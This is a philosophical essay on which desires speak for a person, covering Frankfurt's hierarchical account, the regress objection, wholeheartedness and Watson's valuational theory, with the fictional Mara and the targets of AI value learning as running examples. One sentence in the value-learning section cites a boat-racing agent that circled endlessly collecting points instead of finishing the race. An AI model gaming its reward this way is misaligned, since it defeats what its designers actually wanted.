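# Which Desires Speak for a Person: Depth, Endorsement and the Target of Value Learning

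## Strong, endorsed and central desires

People do not stand behind everything they want. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Philosophers of action and motivation ask what separates a desire that is a person's own from one that she merely undergoes. They call standing behind a desire identification, and they call a desire that she feels but does not regard as hers an alien desire. Much of the present debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which explained identification by a person's attitudes towards her own desires. Other philosophers explain it by her value judgments, her plans, or how much else in her mind depends on the desire. The question is also practical, because anyone who tries to help another person has to decide which of her desires to go by. Artificial intelligence researchers face the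 same decision when they build systems that infer what people want.

"Desire" has a broad sense in this literature, so knowing that someone desires a thing tells us rather little about where she stands on it. On one common theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. A woman who wants a mango may still never get up to fetch one. She also doesn't have to like what she wants. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* describes a weak sense of wanting in which people want to go to the dentist while finding the prospect unappealing or even repugnant. According to Frankfurt, a person may even want something without having any feeling about it, without knowing that she wants it, or while sincerely believing that she does not.

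### Mara's four desires

Mara is a fictional lawyer in her late thirties. Most evenings she wants to scroll on her phone. She usually gives in, and she wishes she didn't have the desire.

She also wants to outdo her brother. She went into law because he did, she joined her firm because it ranks above his, and she runs marathons because he runs them. She thinks the rivalry is childish and disowns it.

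She also wants to be an attentive friend, one who remembers a friend's hospital appointment and rings afterwards. She is glad to have this desire, though her job, her home and most of her plans would stay the same without it. Finally, as she leaves the office one day, she has a passing wish to walk home in the rain.

| What Mara wants | How strong | Her attitude to the desire | What else depends on it |
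|---|---|---|---|
| To scroll on her phone | Strong and frequent | Wishes it gone | Little |
| To outdo her brother | Moderate, but persistent | Disowns it | Career, firm, pastimes |
| To be an attentive friend | Moderate, often loses to the phone | Endorses it | Little |
| To walk home in the rain | Slight and brief | None | Nothing |

One of these desires speaks for Mara if someone who wanted to know what she really wants should go by it. Anyone who goes by strength will pick the desire to scroll. On the simplest measure of strength, her strongest desire is the one she acts on. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, mentions this measure and calls it perhaps trivial, because if strength is defined this way, saying that she acted on her strongest desire explains nothing. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, look instead at how much a person would pay for one outcome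 over another if the choice were up to her. They treat the result as a fact about her at a particular time, and Mara's result varies greatly over the day. At ten in the evening she would give up a good deal for another half-hour with the phone, though at breakfast she might pay for software that locks it.

A desire is central to the extent that a person's other desires, beliefs and plans depend on it, though measuring that dependence is harder. Mara's rivalry with her brother is central because her choice of profession, her firm and her marathons make no sense without it. Mara may say that the rivalry "isn't really me", but there is a good case for not taking her word for it. Sayre-McCord and Smith imagine an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to drink not to move her. They argue that the desire may still be a central part of who she is, one she could disown only disingenuously. Their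 argument rests mainly on stability, meaning how well a desire survives experience, new information and reflection. Stability and centrality often go together, but they are different properties. Mara could keep scrolling on her phone every night for thirty years without anything else in her life coming to depend on it.

If a friend asked Mara which of these desires she was willing to answer for, she would pick the desire to be attentive, not the ones about the phone or the brother, and she would be speaking with some knowledge of her own case. This willingness to answer for a desire is endorsement, which philosophers explain variously as a further desire, a judgment of value or a settled policy.

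These answers usually pick out the same desires. A parent's desire for her children to do well, for example, is usually strong, central to her life and endorsed by her. Mara's desires don't fit this pattern. Her wish to walk in the rain is a useful test of all three criteria because it scores low on each, yet it would be odd to say that it counts for nothing. If she would enjoy the walk and has nothing more important to do at home, she seems to need no further justification for taking it.

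### Desires about desires

Mara's attitude to her scrolling is also a desire, but its object is another desire. In *Free Will XII*, his lecture notes on Frankfurt, Holton defines a first-order desire as a desire for anything other than a desire. All four of Mara's desires in the table are first-order. A second-order desire is a desire to have or to lack some desire. Mara has at least two of these, the wish that her urge to scroll would go away and the wish to keep caring about her friends, but she has none about her desire concerning the rain.

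Wanting to be rid of an urge is different from wanting not to act on it, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Mara is on a night train with no signal, and she wants both not to scroll and not to have the urge to scroll. She gets the first because she can't scroll, but not the second, because she spends three hours reaching for her pocket. Frankfurt's theory is based on a narrower kind of second-order desire, the desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act.

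A desire counts as second-order because of what it is about, regardless of its quality. Frankfurt writes that a person may be capricious or irresponsible in forming preferences about her own motives, and that there is as much room for conflict and self-deception among these preferences as among ordinary wants. Mara might wish to lose her taste for sweets because of an advertisement she half remembers. If her second thoughts about the phone deserve more weight than the urge, there must be some reason beyond their being second-order.

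### Power and authority

A desire's power is its capacity to move a person, and its authority is its claim to settle what she should do or what others should do for her. On Tuesday night, Mara's desire to scroll on her phone is the more powerful one, but it doesn't follow that she ought to scroll. If she forgets to ring her friend, her desire to be attentive may still have had authority that evening. With enough patience and a log of her evenings, a psychologist could measure the power of each of Mara's desires, but couldn't tell from the log which of them she should follow.

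The distinction is much older than the modern debate. In his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), the English clergyman Joseph Butler relies on it to defend the natural supremacy of conscience, the faculty that approves or disapproves of our affections and actions. In the second sermon, he asks that every action follow "some other rule than the strength and prevalency of any principle or passion". In *Sermon III. Upon the Natural Supremacy of Conscience*, he compares human nature to a civil constitution, whose members differ in strength and stand under one supreme authority. The comparison is a good one because a mob may overpower a magistrate without acquiring his office. Most of the recent literature accepts Butler's distinction but rejects his view that conscience has the supreme authority. Watson, for instance, starts from the observation that what a person most wants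 may not be what she is finally moved to get.

Even if Mara does, on balance, prefer scrolling to ringing her friend, we can still ask whether she has reason to follow that preference and whether anyone else has reason to cater to it. A sceptic will object that her evenings show what she prefers, and that her complaints about the phone are weak evidence because people do profess wishes when doing so requires nothing of them. That may be right about what Mara wants, but it doesn't settle whether her preference has authority.

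### Four things authority can mean

Philosophers mean different things when they give a desire authority. Sometimes they mean that when the person acts on the desire, the act can be credited to her, where credit includes blame. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* holds that when human beings deliberate and then act, the actions are attributable to them and not just to attitudes or events inside them. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wanting his desire to abstain to prevail, can say that the force moving him is not his own. Mara may want to say this about the phone, but it is less clear that she can say it about a cutting remark to her brother at a family dinner, however much she disowns the rivalry behind it. Scanlon observes that, over twenty-five years of articles, Frankfurt's concern moved from ownership of desires as a precondition of moral appraisal to an ideal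 of psychic health. Those concerns are separate, since a friend whom Mara neglects may fairly hold it against her even if Mara is badly divided about it.

A claim about a desire's authority may also be a claim about welfare, namely that satisfying the desire makes the person's life go better. Whether it does has little to do with whether the desire is deep or endorsed. The walk in the rain may do Mara good even though she has never given it a thought. Her wish to be an attentive friend may leave her with less sleep and money, and she values it largely for the good it does other people. A desire's strength is also a poor guide to welfare. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) points out that ignorance, addiction or heavy discounting of the future can lead people to want things that harm them. He also worries, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people in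 deprived circumstances may come to want less because they have adapted to having little. Such people could get everything they wanted and still be badly off.

Another claim about a desire is that it gives the person a reason to act. Some philosophers hold that any desire gives at least a weak reason to do what would satisfy it, so Mara's desire to outdo her brother would give her some reason to take on a case he would envy. Others reply that wanting a thing is never in itself a reason to pursue it, because people need reasons for their desires just as they do for their actions. Gabriel illustrates the disagreement with a person who devotes her life to counting blades of grass in a field, at the expense of her health and relationships. For those who think that reason also judges ends, the project is irrational because its goal is worthless. On the view he traces to David Hume, full information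 and good instrumental reasoning are compatible with any end, so the grass-counter need not be making a mistake. Reasons in this sense are not limited to self-interest, since Mara has reason to keep a promise to a friend on an evening when she would be happier at home.

Finally, authority can mean that the desire gives a helper a reason to serve it, which depends partly on the helper's own position. Even if Mara's rivalry gave her some reason to hope that her brother misses a promotion, it would not give a colleague who could arrange this a reason to do so. Conversely, a guest's wish for a third glass of wine may give her host a reason to pour it, even though it will do her no good, because how she spends the evening is up to her. Cases are harder when the person's own requests conflict. On Sunday Mara asks her partner to hide the phone on weeknights, and on Tuesday at ten she asks for it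 back. He cannot satisfy both requests, so he cannot decide what to do by following the rule "do what she wants".

Showing that a desire has authority in one of these senses may not show that it has authority in the others. Sayre-McCord and Smith accept that an addiction can be part of who a person is, but deny that this fact carries normative weight by itself. Mara's rivalry may well be hers in their sense, but that does not settle whether it is good for her, whether she has reason to act on it, or whether anyone should help her pursue it.

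### Value learning

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want or value from evidence and act on the result. It is appealing because a person's aims are hard to write down in advance. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The designers normally have to specify that reward themselves, and they can get it wrong. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designers instead supply examples of behavior, and the system infers a reward function that the behavior would maximize. A system could also draw on other evidence, such as instructions, stated wishes or corrections, but it is hard to tell how far any of this evidence reveals a person's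 considered preferences. The value-learning target is what the system tries to infer.

Suppose Mara has an assistant of this kind that manages her phone, calendar and messages. If its designers target the preferences her behaviour reveals, it will have the feed open by nine. If they target the wishes she endorses, it will silence the phone and remind her that her friend came out of hospital today. If they target the desires that most of her life depends on, it will forward vacancies at firms that outrank her brother's. The designers cannot avoid this choice by leaving it to the data because, as Gabriel argues, methods that learn from examples still leave open what the system ought to align with and which data it should learn from. He finds it unclear why revealed preferences should have any "weight or authority" in deciding what artificial agents ought to do. An assistant that simply obeyed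 Mara's latest tap on the screen would also favour some of her desires over others, because it would serve whichever was strongest at the moment. It could ask her instead, which seems more respectful, but then it would rely on what she says when asked, and she will answer differently at breakfast than at ten at night.

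## Frankfurt's account of the will, from second-order desires to wholeheartedness

Mara gives one answer about her phone at breakfast and another at ten at night. Frankfurt's theory is meant to explain how one of those answers could be hers in a way that the other is not. He worked on it for more than thirty years and revised it several times, partly because critics kept pointing out that it assumed the identification it was supposed to explain.

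### Second-order volitions and the three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, or would move her if the occasion came. Someone has what he calls a second-order volition when she wants a particular first-order desire to be her will. Not every second-order desire is a second-order volition. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew how the craving feels. The doctor wants to desire the drug, but he doesn't want to act on that desire.

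Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton, and he denies that wantons are persons. A wanton does whatever it is most inclined to do and has no preference about which inclination that is. Frankfurt counts animals and small children as wantons, and he thinks adults may be wanton about some of their desires. Wantons can still be clever. In his two 2004 Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005), he mentions an insect that keeps moving to places his hand can't easily reach. He thinks the insect behaves intelligently but never decides anything, because it cannot step back from its impulses and make up its mind about them.

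The 1971 essay compares three imaginary drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and has a second-order volition in favour of his desire to abstain. Rostbøll points out that this man must still want the drug, because otherwise he wouldn't be an addict. By forming the volition he has sided with his desire to abstain, so he is defeated when the craving makes him take the drug.

The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires as the unwilling addict, with the same strength, and an observer might not be able to tell the two men apart. But the wanton has no stake in which desire moves him to act, so neither outcome is a victory or a defeat for him.

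The willing addict is glad of his addiction, and if the craving began to fade he would try to restore it. Frankfurt thinks this man's will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought about it, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will.

That odd verdict depends on how Frankfurt understood freedom of the will in 1971. He held that a person exercises it in *securing* the agreement between his will and his second-order volitions. Someone may feel the lack of this freedom, he adds in a passage quoted in Pomona College's course notes, on noticing that the agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". By 2004 Frankfurt's interest had moved from control over one's motives to harmony among them. He then asked only for the agreement itself, which he called volitional unanimity, and allowed that it might come about through blind chance or causes the person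 never controlled. On this later definition, the willing addict seems to have a free will after all.

### The regress objection

Mara wants to scroll on her phone, wants to go to bed, and has a second-order volition that the desire for bed should win. It is natural to say that she stands behind that desire. The regress objection is that the second-order volition can't be what makes this true. It runs as follows:

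1. Both of Mara's first-order desires occur in her, and that alone does not show which of them she stands behind.
2. According to Frankfurt, she stands behind the desire for bed because she has a second-order volition in its favour.
3. But the volition is one more desire that occurs in her, and she could have it without standing behind it.
4. So it can settle where she stands only if she stands behind it as well.
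5. If she needs a third-order desire for that, steps 3 and 4 apply to the third-order desire too, and so on without end.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which real cases support. Suppose Mara's firm values toughness, and after ten years there she has come to wish that sympathy for junior colleagues would stop influencing her. On holiday she notices this wish and dislikes it. The wish is a second-order volition, yet it is about as alien to her as the urge to scroll.

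Watson (1982), in his edited collection *Free Will*, concludes that adding a level merely "elevates wantonness to higher motivational levels". A person might be as indifferent to which of their second-order desires prevails as the wanton addict is to his cravings. Watson suspects that Frankfurt has the explanation backwards, since a higher-order desire seems to have special authority only if the person already identifies with it. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, raises the related problem of people whose second-order desires conflict. Mara might want to be guided by her ambition and also want to be free of it, in which case we could not tell from her second-order desires where she stands.

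Adding more levels of desire would not help, even if a mind could hold them. If each desire gets its standing only from the next one up, no desire in an infinite series has any standing to pass on. Frankfurt therefore has to find a stopping place that doesn't depend on a further desire and explain why stopping there isn't arbitrary.

### Decisions and the checking of a sum

Frankfurt anticipated this objection in 1971. He wrote that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson replied in *Free Agency* that this was arbitrary, because calling a commitment decisive only means refusing to go on to the next level.

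*Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) answers by comparing reflection on one's desires to checking a sum. A woman adds up a column of figures, then adds it again to check the answer. Both additions could contain a mistake, and nothing in arithmetic tells her when to stop checking. If she stops because her attention wanders, she stops arbitrarily. Her stopping is not arbitrary if she is confident of the answer and expects any further check to agree with it, or if she judges that another check would take more effort than the remaining risk of error justifies. Frankfurt thinks that a decisive commitment ends a series of reflections in the way that confidence ends the checking. The person commits herself without reservation, believing that further accurate reflection would not change her mind, and in that sense her commitment already covers the higher levels of reflection she never reaches.

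The comparison shows that people can have good reasons to stop reflecting, but it explains less well why the result has authority. A column of figures has a correct total regardless of anyone's confidence, and each time someone adds it up, the result is evidence of that total. It is hard to find anything that corresponds to the total when Mara decides against the phone. If the corresponding fact is that she ought to prefer sleep, then that fact gives her decision its authority, and Frankfurt does not believe in facts of that kind. If the fact is only that she would not change her mind, then her confidence is a forecast, and even a correct forecast that she will always side with sleep does not by itself explain why that side is hers.

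Frankfurt also distinguishes ranking a desire below another from rejecting it altogether, as such a decision does. People usually rank conflicting desires. If Mara would rather see a film than eat out, and the film has sold out, she eats out and is pleased enough. A rejected desire, by contrast, is "extruded entirely as an outlaw", in Frankfurt's words, which Velleman (2020) quotes in *Self to Self*. The desire may remain as strong as ever, but the conflict is now between it and Mara, who has taken the other side. Frankfurt compares this with the body healing itself, except that a person can become whole again without eliminating the desire that troubled her.

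In the 2004 lectures, Frankfurt applies this to reasons. He imagines being seized, out of nowhere, by a desire to kill his beloved son. He finds it preposterous to think that this gives him even a weak reason to fire his pistol, outweighed by stronger ones. In his view, merely having a desire gives a person no reason to satisfy it: "What it gives him is a problem." The person has to decide whether to identify with the desire, and so give it some place among his priorities, or to give it none. This is easy to accept in the murder case, because hardly anyone wants to find something in favour of the shooting. It is less clear in the phone case. If Mara has outlawed her desire to scroll, Frankfurt's view implies that the desire gives her no reason at all to look at the phone, though she might reasonably think that half an hour of mild amusement counts for something.

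Another weakness of decision as a stopping place is that a decision is itself a mental event, and a person can be estranged from it as she can from a desire. On New Year's Eve Mara sincerely decides to become someone who gets up at five, but by the next afternoon the decision feels like somebody else's. Frankfurt came to accept a general version of this point. Helm reports his argument in *Freedom of the Heart*: wholeheartedness can't consist in any particular attitude, belief, feeling or intention, because the person would then have to be wholehearted about that too.

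### Satisfaction, resignation and depression

*The Faintest Passion* (1992) proposes satisfaction as the stopping place. On this account, a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Helm quotes Frankfurt's definition of satisfaction as a state of the whole psychic system that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". It is not a feeling of contentment. Mara is satisfied with her wish that the phone should lose if she has no tendency to revise or withdraw that wish.

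This also determines what Frankfurt means by wholeheartedness. A wholehearted person may still have strong contrary desires. Frankfurt requires only that she be "resolutely on the side of one of the forces struggling within" her, in a sentence Velleman quotes from the essay. Mara could be wholehearted about her evenings and still reach for the phone every ten minutes. An ambivalent person, in contrast, is divided over which side she is on.

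Satisfaction seems to stop the regress. We can ask whether a person endorses an attitude, but satisfaction is the absence of any interest in changing, not another attitude, so it doesn't need further endorsement. The stopping place also isn't arbitrary in the way Watson complained of, because nobody chooses it. Mara may reflect on her wish, find no inclination to go back on it, and turn to something else.

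But people also fail to seek change when they have given up. Suppose Mara is depressed in February. She forms a listless preference for letting her evenings go to scrolling on her phone, since that is easiest, and she has no desire to change this preference. By Frankfurt's definition, she now identifies with scrolling. When she recovers in April, she is appalled. The philosopher Michael Bratman raised this sort of objection in *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), arguing that satisfaction may come from depression or exhaustion and would then not amount to taking a stand.

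Frankfurt anticipated part of this. According to a note in Helm, he requires that the person endorse the absence of resistance on self-conscious reflection, so that she takes responsibility for her desire and isn't simply apathetic about it. If endorsing the absence means adopting another attitude, the regress begins again. *The Faintest Passion* suggests a milder requirement, that the person's lack of any wish to change should result from her own appreciation of her condition. That avoids the regress and rules out people who have never thought about the matter. It less clearly rules out depression, because depressed people reflect a great deal and their reflection is part of the problem.

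Frankfurt later accepted that resignation can count as consent. People take responsibility for what they find in themselves, he writes, when they consent to it "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation". He similarly reads Spinoza's highest good, *acquiescentia in se ipso*, as a willing acceptance of one's motives, possibly without enthusiasm. This is believable as an account of what makes a motive one's own. A man who says of his bad temper "well, that's how I am" has stopped treating it as foreign to him, and his family may fairly hold him responsible for it. But the account is much less believable as a guide to what he would like other people to encourage in him.

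Other critics think that satisfaction leaves out too much. Helm complains that Frankfurt makes caring consist in the lack of certain mental states, which seems too passive for something people do. Someone may, without inner conflict, endorse a desire to help the victims of a distant famine yet not really care about them. A spurned parent may care deeply about his child while wishing he cared less, so his caring is not wholehearted. Wagner (2011), in *Reflectivity, Caring and Agency*, argues that neither commitment nor satisfaction gives second-order desires a firm basis, which must come from what the person already cares about. Satisfaction answers the regress, but a desire can go unopposed for reasons that have no bearing on whether it deserves to guide anyone.

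### Caring and what a person cannot will

From *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) onwards, Frankfurt also asked what unifies a person's will over time, and whether there are limits to what she can will.

The 2004 lectures explain caring by contrast with an idle impulse to flick away a crumb. Frankfurt supposes he is quite willing to act on this impulse, so his will is not in conflict, but he would not mind at all if the desire vanished before he acted. When a person cares about something, he wants to go on wanting it. He feels that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and he is disposed to refresh it when it fades. This fuller account resolves Helm's famine case, since a donor who would not notice his concern fading does not care in Frankfurt's sense. It does not resolve the case of the spurned parent, who would be relieved to want less.

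People cannot give up some of their cares, and Frankfurt says that these involve volitional necessity. In *On the Necessity of Ideals* (1993), he describes a mother who concludes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and decides to do so. When the moment comes, she finds that she can't bring herself to do it, although she hasn't reconsidered her reasons.

An inability of that kind may look like a phobia or an addiction, which can also make an action impossible. Velleman reconstructs the conditions by which Frankfurt tries to tell them apart:

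- The person can't bring herself to do the thing, although she has the strength and skill for it.
- What stops her is a motive that she endorses, so the constraint comes from her own will.
- She can't help endorsing that motive, and she can't bring herself to try to change this.

A woman whose phobia stops her from flying meets only the first condition if she hates the phobia and would take a pill to get rid of it. As Frankfurt understands the mother, she wouldn't take a pill that made it easy to part with her child.

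Love is Frankfurt's main example of volitional necessity. He defines love as an involuntary concern for the good of something for its own sake, where the lover accepts no substitute for that thing. He denies that love has to respond to value. Parents, he says, ordinarily see their children as valuable because they love them, rather than the other way around. Someone who loves a person doesn't need to work out whether she has a reason to help him, because her love already makes his need a reason for her.

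At this point it matters less that a person might stop her reflections arbitrarily, because she has no choice about where they stop. But she also has no choice about many things that have no authority over her, so Frankfurt has to explain why love does have authority. He answers that an addict submits to his craving unwillingly, whereas a lover cannot help wholeheartedly wanting to be as he is. Frankfurt compares this with politics, where he thinks legitimate authority can come only from the will of the governed. Butler held that conscience has its authority by nature, whereas for Frankfurt an authority within the self needs the person's consent, even though she can't withhold it in the case of love.

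The willing addict is a difficult case for this answer. He can't resist the drug, he is glad of that, and if his craving faded he would revive it. If we add that he can't help being glad, his dependence is structured much like love. Frankfurt would presumably reply that addiction begins and persists outside the will. But he also insists that anything can cause love, and says that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, whatever caused those characters. These claims make it difficult for him to disqualify the addict's devotion because of its origin.

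### Velleman's critique and the defence of ambivalence

In some essays Frankfurt went further and described volitional necessities as a person's essence. In a note to *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, which Velleman quotes, he writes of Agamemnon at Aulis, torn between love for his daughter and love for the army he commands. Whichever he sacrifices, he betrays himself, and in a sense the man he had been no longer exists. Frankfurt concludes that a person's essential concerns have "not simply power but authority" because she can't oppose them without drastic injury to herself.

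Velleman's "Identification and Identity" suggests that this cannot be literally true. Agamemnon survives the sacrifice, and his wife later murders him for it. People who change their deepest loyalties remain the same people, and they often have to answer for the change. Velleman suggests that they lose their conception of themselves, which they may rebuild. He mentions fundamentalist Christian students who feel that a class discussion of same-sex marriage threatens their identities. If changing their minds would literally end them, they would have a very strong reason never to reconsider. If it would only force them to revise how they think of themselves, some resistance is understandable, but much less.

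Velleman's other charge concerns the ideal of wholeheartedness itself. He suspects that people find it attractive because they are afraid of their own feelings. His evidence is Sigmund Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who loved his father desperately, hated him violently, and suffered from compulsions to do something and then undo it. Freud attributed the illness to the way the man dealt with his ambivalence, rather than to the ambivalence itself. He acknowledged the love and repressed the hatred, and when he first told Freud of his hostile thoughts, he broke off to insist that they were "entirely foreign and repugnant to him". Velleman concludes that the man suffered from something close to the treatment Frankfurt prescribes, and that he should have accepted the hostility as part of himself and let his other feelings for his father modify it.

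Velleman grants that Frankfurt recommends conscious rejection, and that the Rat Man instead hid his hatred from himself, but he thinks conscious rejection would hardly have been healthier. Frankfurt, lecturing a few years after Velleman's essay first appeared, made rejection and repression harder to separate. He describes dissociation as a kind of psychic immune response, which may work without a person's awareness and which sets up "barriers of repression and inhibition". He adds that an alien thought may be an important sign of what is going on in someone's unconscious, so he isn't advising people to ignore such thoughts.

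One patient, interpreted through Freud's theory, is weak evidence about mental health in general. Velleman's argument is more convincing as an appeal to ordinary experience. Mara's rivalry with her brother probably contains some old anger, and she also loves him. If she treats the anger as an outlaw, she may never learn that it began when their parents paid for his training but not hers, or that part of it is fair. If she lets it mingle with the love, she might end up with a grievance she can talk to him about. People have less to learn from a sudden impulse to jump out of a window, and Frankfurt's advice looks better in that case. Which advice is better depends largely on whether a person can learn something from the desire, and she may be unable to tell until she stops pushing it away.

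Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that wholeheartedness is not an ideal, because in some cases ambivalence contributes to a person's well-being. In a similar case, Mara's ambivalence about staying in law might keep her from signing a ten-year partnership agreement that she would regret. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* extends the criticism to ethics and objects to the idea that personal integrity consists in a harmonious self with consistent volitions.

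Frankfurt had conceded some of this in advance. In *The Faintest Passion* he allows that ambivalence can sometimes be reasonable, but he denies that anyone could want it for its own sake. The partnership case fits that reply well enough, because Mara's doubts are useful to her only while she is working out what to do. The reply fits less well where both sides of a person's ambivalence respond to something real, as when a daughter loves and resents a father who was both generous and cruel. She may not want to be divided about him, but she might reasonably think that a settled attitude would misrepresent who he was.

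In the 2004 lectures, Frankfurt is more candid about how divided people are. He says that often the best one can report is that part of a person loves something and part of him does not. To keep the discussion manageable, he then stipulates that the lovers in his argument never waver. In a footnote he adds that some people may face conflicts they cannot resolve, and that they can only cut off one part of themselves or live with the turmoil. So his claims about love's authority apply directly only to people who are already undivided, and he offers less to the others.

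### What the account implies about Mara and about being right

Mara's desire to be an attentive friend most clearly speaks for her. She is glad to have it and would presumably be troubled if it faded. When she forgets to ring a friend after a hospital appointment, she feels she has let something slip. She often looks at her phone instead of acting on this desire, but on Frankfurt's account a desire's strength has no bearing on whether it is hers.

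The desire to scroll is alien to her if she opposes it wholeheartedly, but what she says at breakfast doesn't show that she does. When she asks for the phone back at ten, an alien urge may be overpowering her, or she may be changing sides. If she changes sides every night, she is ambivalent, and neither position is yet fully her own.

Mara's rivalry with her brother is harder to classify. Her career and her marathons depend on it, but for Frankfurt that does not make it hers, and she disowns it. Yet Frankfurt warns that people are often wrong about what they care about, and that the truth about the will does not depend on what anyone thinks or wishes. If Mara has never tried to resist the rivalry, and quietly renews it whenever her brother wins a case, she may be mistaken when she says that it "isn't really me". She may have consented to it in the weary way that Frankfurt describes.

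On Frankfurt's 1971 account, Mara would be wanton about her wish to walk home in the rain, since she has no second-order volition either way. In the lectures, Frankfurt instead treats identification as the default, which people generally don't notice. The wish belongs to Mara because she is willing for it to move her, although it matters to her about as much as the crumb. It ranks low among her priorities, whereas an outlawed desire has no place among them.

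Wanting something wholeheartedly doesn't make Mara right to want it. Frankfurt never required second-order volitions to be moral or wise, and in the lectures he denies that anything is important independently of what people care about. Mara can still be mistaken about what to care about, because she can misunderstand the thing she loves, overlook a conflict between two of her loves, or be wrong about what she loves. Once she has learned all she can about these matters, Frankfurt holds, "There is nothing else to get right." He does call someone irrational who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratch on his finger, but he means that such a person has a deformed will, not that he has made an error.

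Frankfurt thinks that what a person wholeheartedly loves has the highest authority for her in determining what she has reason to do. Loving wholeheartedly doesn't guarantee that her life will go well, since he grants that inner harmony can coexist with terrible suffering and failure. It also doesn't give other people a reason to help her. What someone else cares about may require him to destroy what she loves, and Frankfurt accepts that there may be no convincing ground for calling either of them mistaken. Their only options may be to keep apart or fight it out.

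## Value judgments, plans and cares as rival accounts

Many of Frankfurt's critics accepted his idea that a person has a standpoint of her own, from which she can disown some of what moves her, but doubted that it consists of desires about desires. They proposed value judgments, long-term policies or cares instead. These are also mental states, and a person can in principle feel estranged from almost any kind of mental state. Each proposal therefore has to answer the Authority Problem, a general version of the regress objection.

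### The Authority Problem

Suppose a theory holds that Mara stands behind a desire when some further state of hers supports it. The supporting state might be a second-order volition, a value judgment or something else. If Mara could be alienated from that state too, the theorist has two options, and neither is attractive:

- He can require Mara to identify with the supporting state as well, which restarts the regress.
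- He can let the supporting state speak for her even if she doesn't identify with it. But then he has no obvious ground for refusing the same privilege to ordinary desires. Mara's urge to scroll failed to speak for her because she felt estranged from it, and now a state from which she feels just as estranged succeeds.

A theorist could solve the problem of alienation by finding a kind of state from which nobody can be alienated. Alternatively, the theorist could accept that people sometimes disown the favoured state, and give an independent reason why it still speaks for them. That reason would have to apply to the favoured state but not to urges.

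### Watson on valuing and wanting

Watson begins with a disagreement between Hume and Plato. Hume holds that reason works out what is true and how to get what one already wants, but cannot rank ends. Plato holds that reason judges which ends are worth having, and that to judge a thing good is already to want it. If Plato is roughly right, people have at least two independent sources of motivation, their judgments about what is good and their appetites and emotions. "What Mara most wants" is then ambiguous, since it may mean what she desires most strongly or what she ranks highest.

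Sometimes people want what they don't value at all. Watson imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother sees no merit in drowning the child, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. Lasting desires can be like this too. A man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work sees nothing to be said for satisfying them, so in his own view he loses nothing by abstaining. A man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him does give up something he values. More commonly, people see some value in what they want but want it more strongly than that value warrants, as Mara probably does with the phone.

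On Watson's account, a person's values are the aims and principles that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". These values make up her valuational system, which combines with her factual beliefs to yield judgments about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that actually move her. The two systems overlap a good deal, because someone who never felt any inclination to pursue a value would not really hold it. But a person can be moved to do something she does not judge best, and Watson thinks this explains how her own will can obstruct her. For example, a kleptomaniac steals on purpose, but his desire to steal operates independently of his judgments about what is worth doing.

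Watson's account allows appetites to shape what people value. He points out that people value eating and sex partly because they have appetites for them, and that many would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules removed their hunger and replaced their meals. An attitude can also sound moral without being a value. A man brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it when he no longer sees any justification for staying married. His aversion is then as independent of his judgment as hunger is. The source of a desire matters here, and one desire can have several sources. Mara may want to win a case both because her client deserves to win and because her brother has just lost one.

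Watson also thinks that Frankfurt misdescribes deliberation. People usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires should prevail, and they may settle on something they had never wanted before. Suppose Mara judges that her friend needs a call tonight. The judgment gives her a desire to ring, and her reasons for ringing are also reasons to want that desire to outweigh the urge to scroll. She therefore forms a second-order volition, but it follows from her judgment and gets whatever standing it has from that judgment.

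Watson answers the Authority Problem by arguing that nobody can dissociate herself from her whole valuational system. She can repudiate one of her values only on the basis of others she still holds, and once she repudiates a value, it drops out of the system. If she tried to repudiate everything, she would have no point of view left from which to do it. This is a good argument that people need some evaluative standpoint, but it doesn't show that each judgment within the standpoint speaks for the person. Mara may coolly judge that she ought to read more serious novels. None of her other values opposes this judgment, and it occasionally gives her a faint inclination to read one. She might still feel that the judgment belongs to the sort of person she was brought up to admire.

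In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson gave up part of this view, conceding that it was too rationalistic because it equated valuing something with judging it good. A person may judge something valuable without caring much about it. She may also embrace an action she doesn't judge best, because it is fun or thrilling, and feel no guilt about it. For example, Mara might walk home in the rain when she thinks she ought to take a taxi and prepare for tomorrow's hearing, and enjoy every minute without feeling that anything has overpowered her. Her judgment about what is best then doesn't determine which desire represents her.

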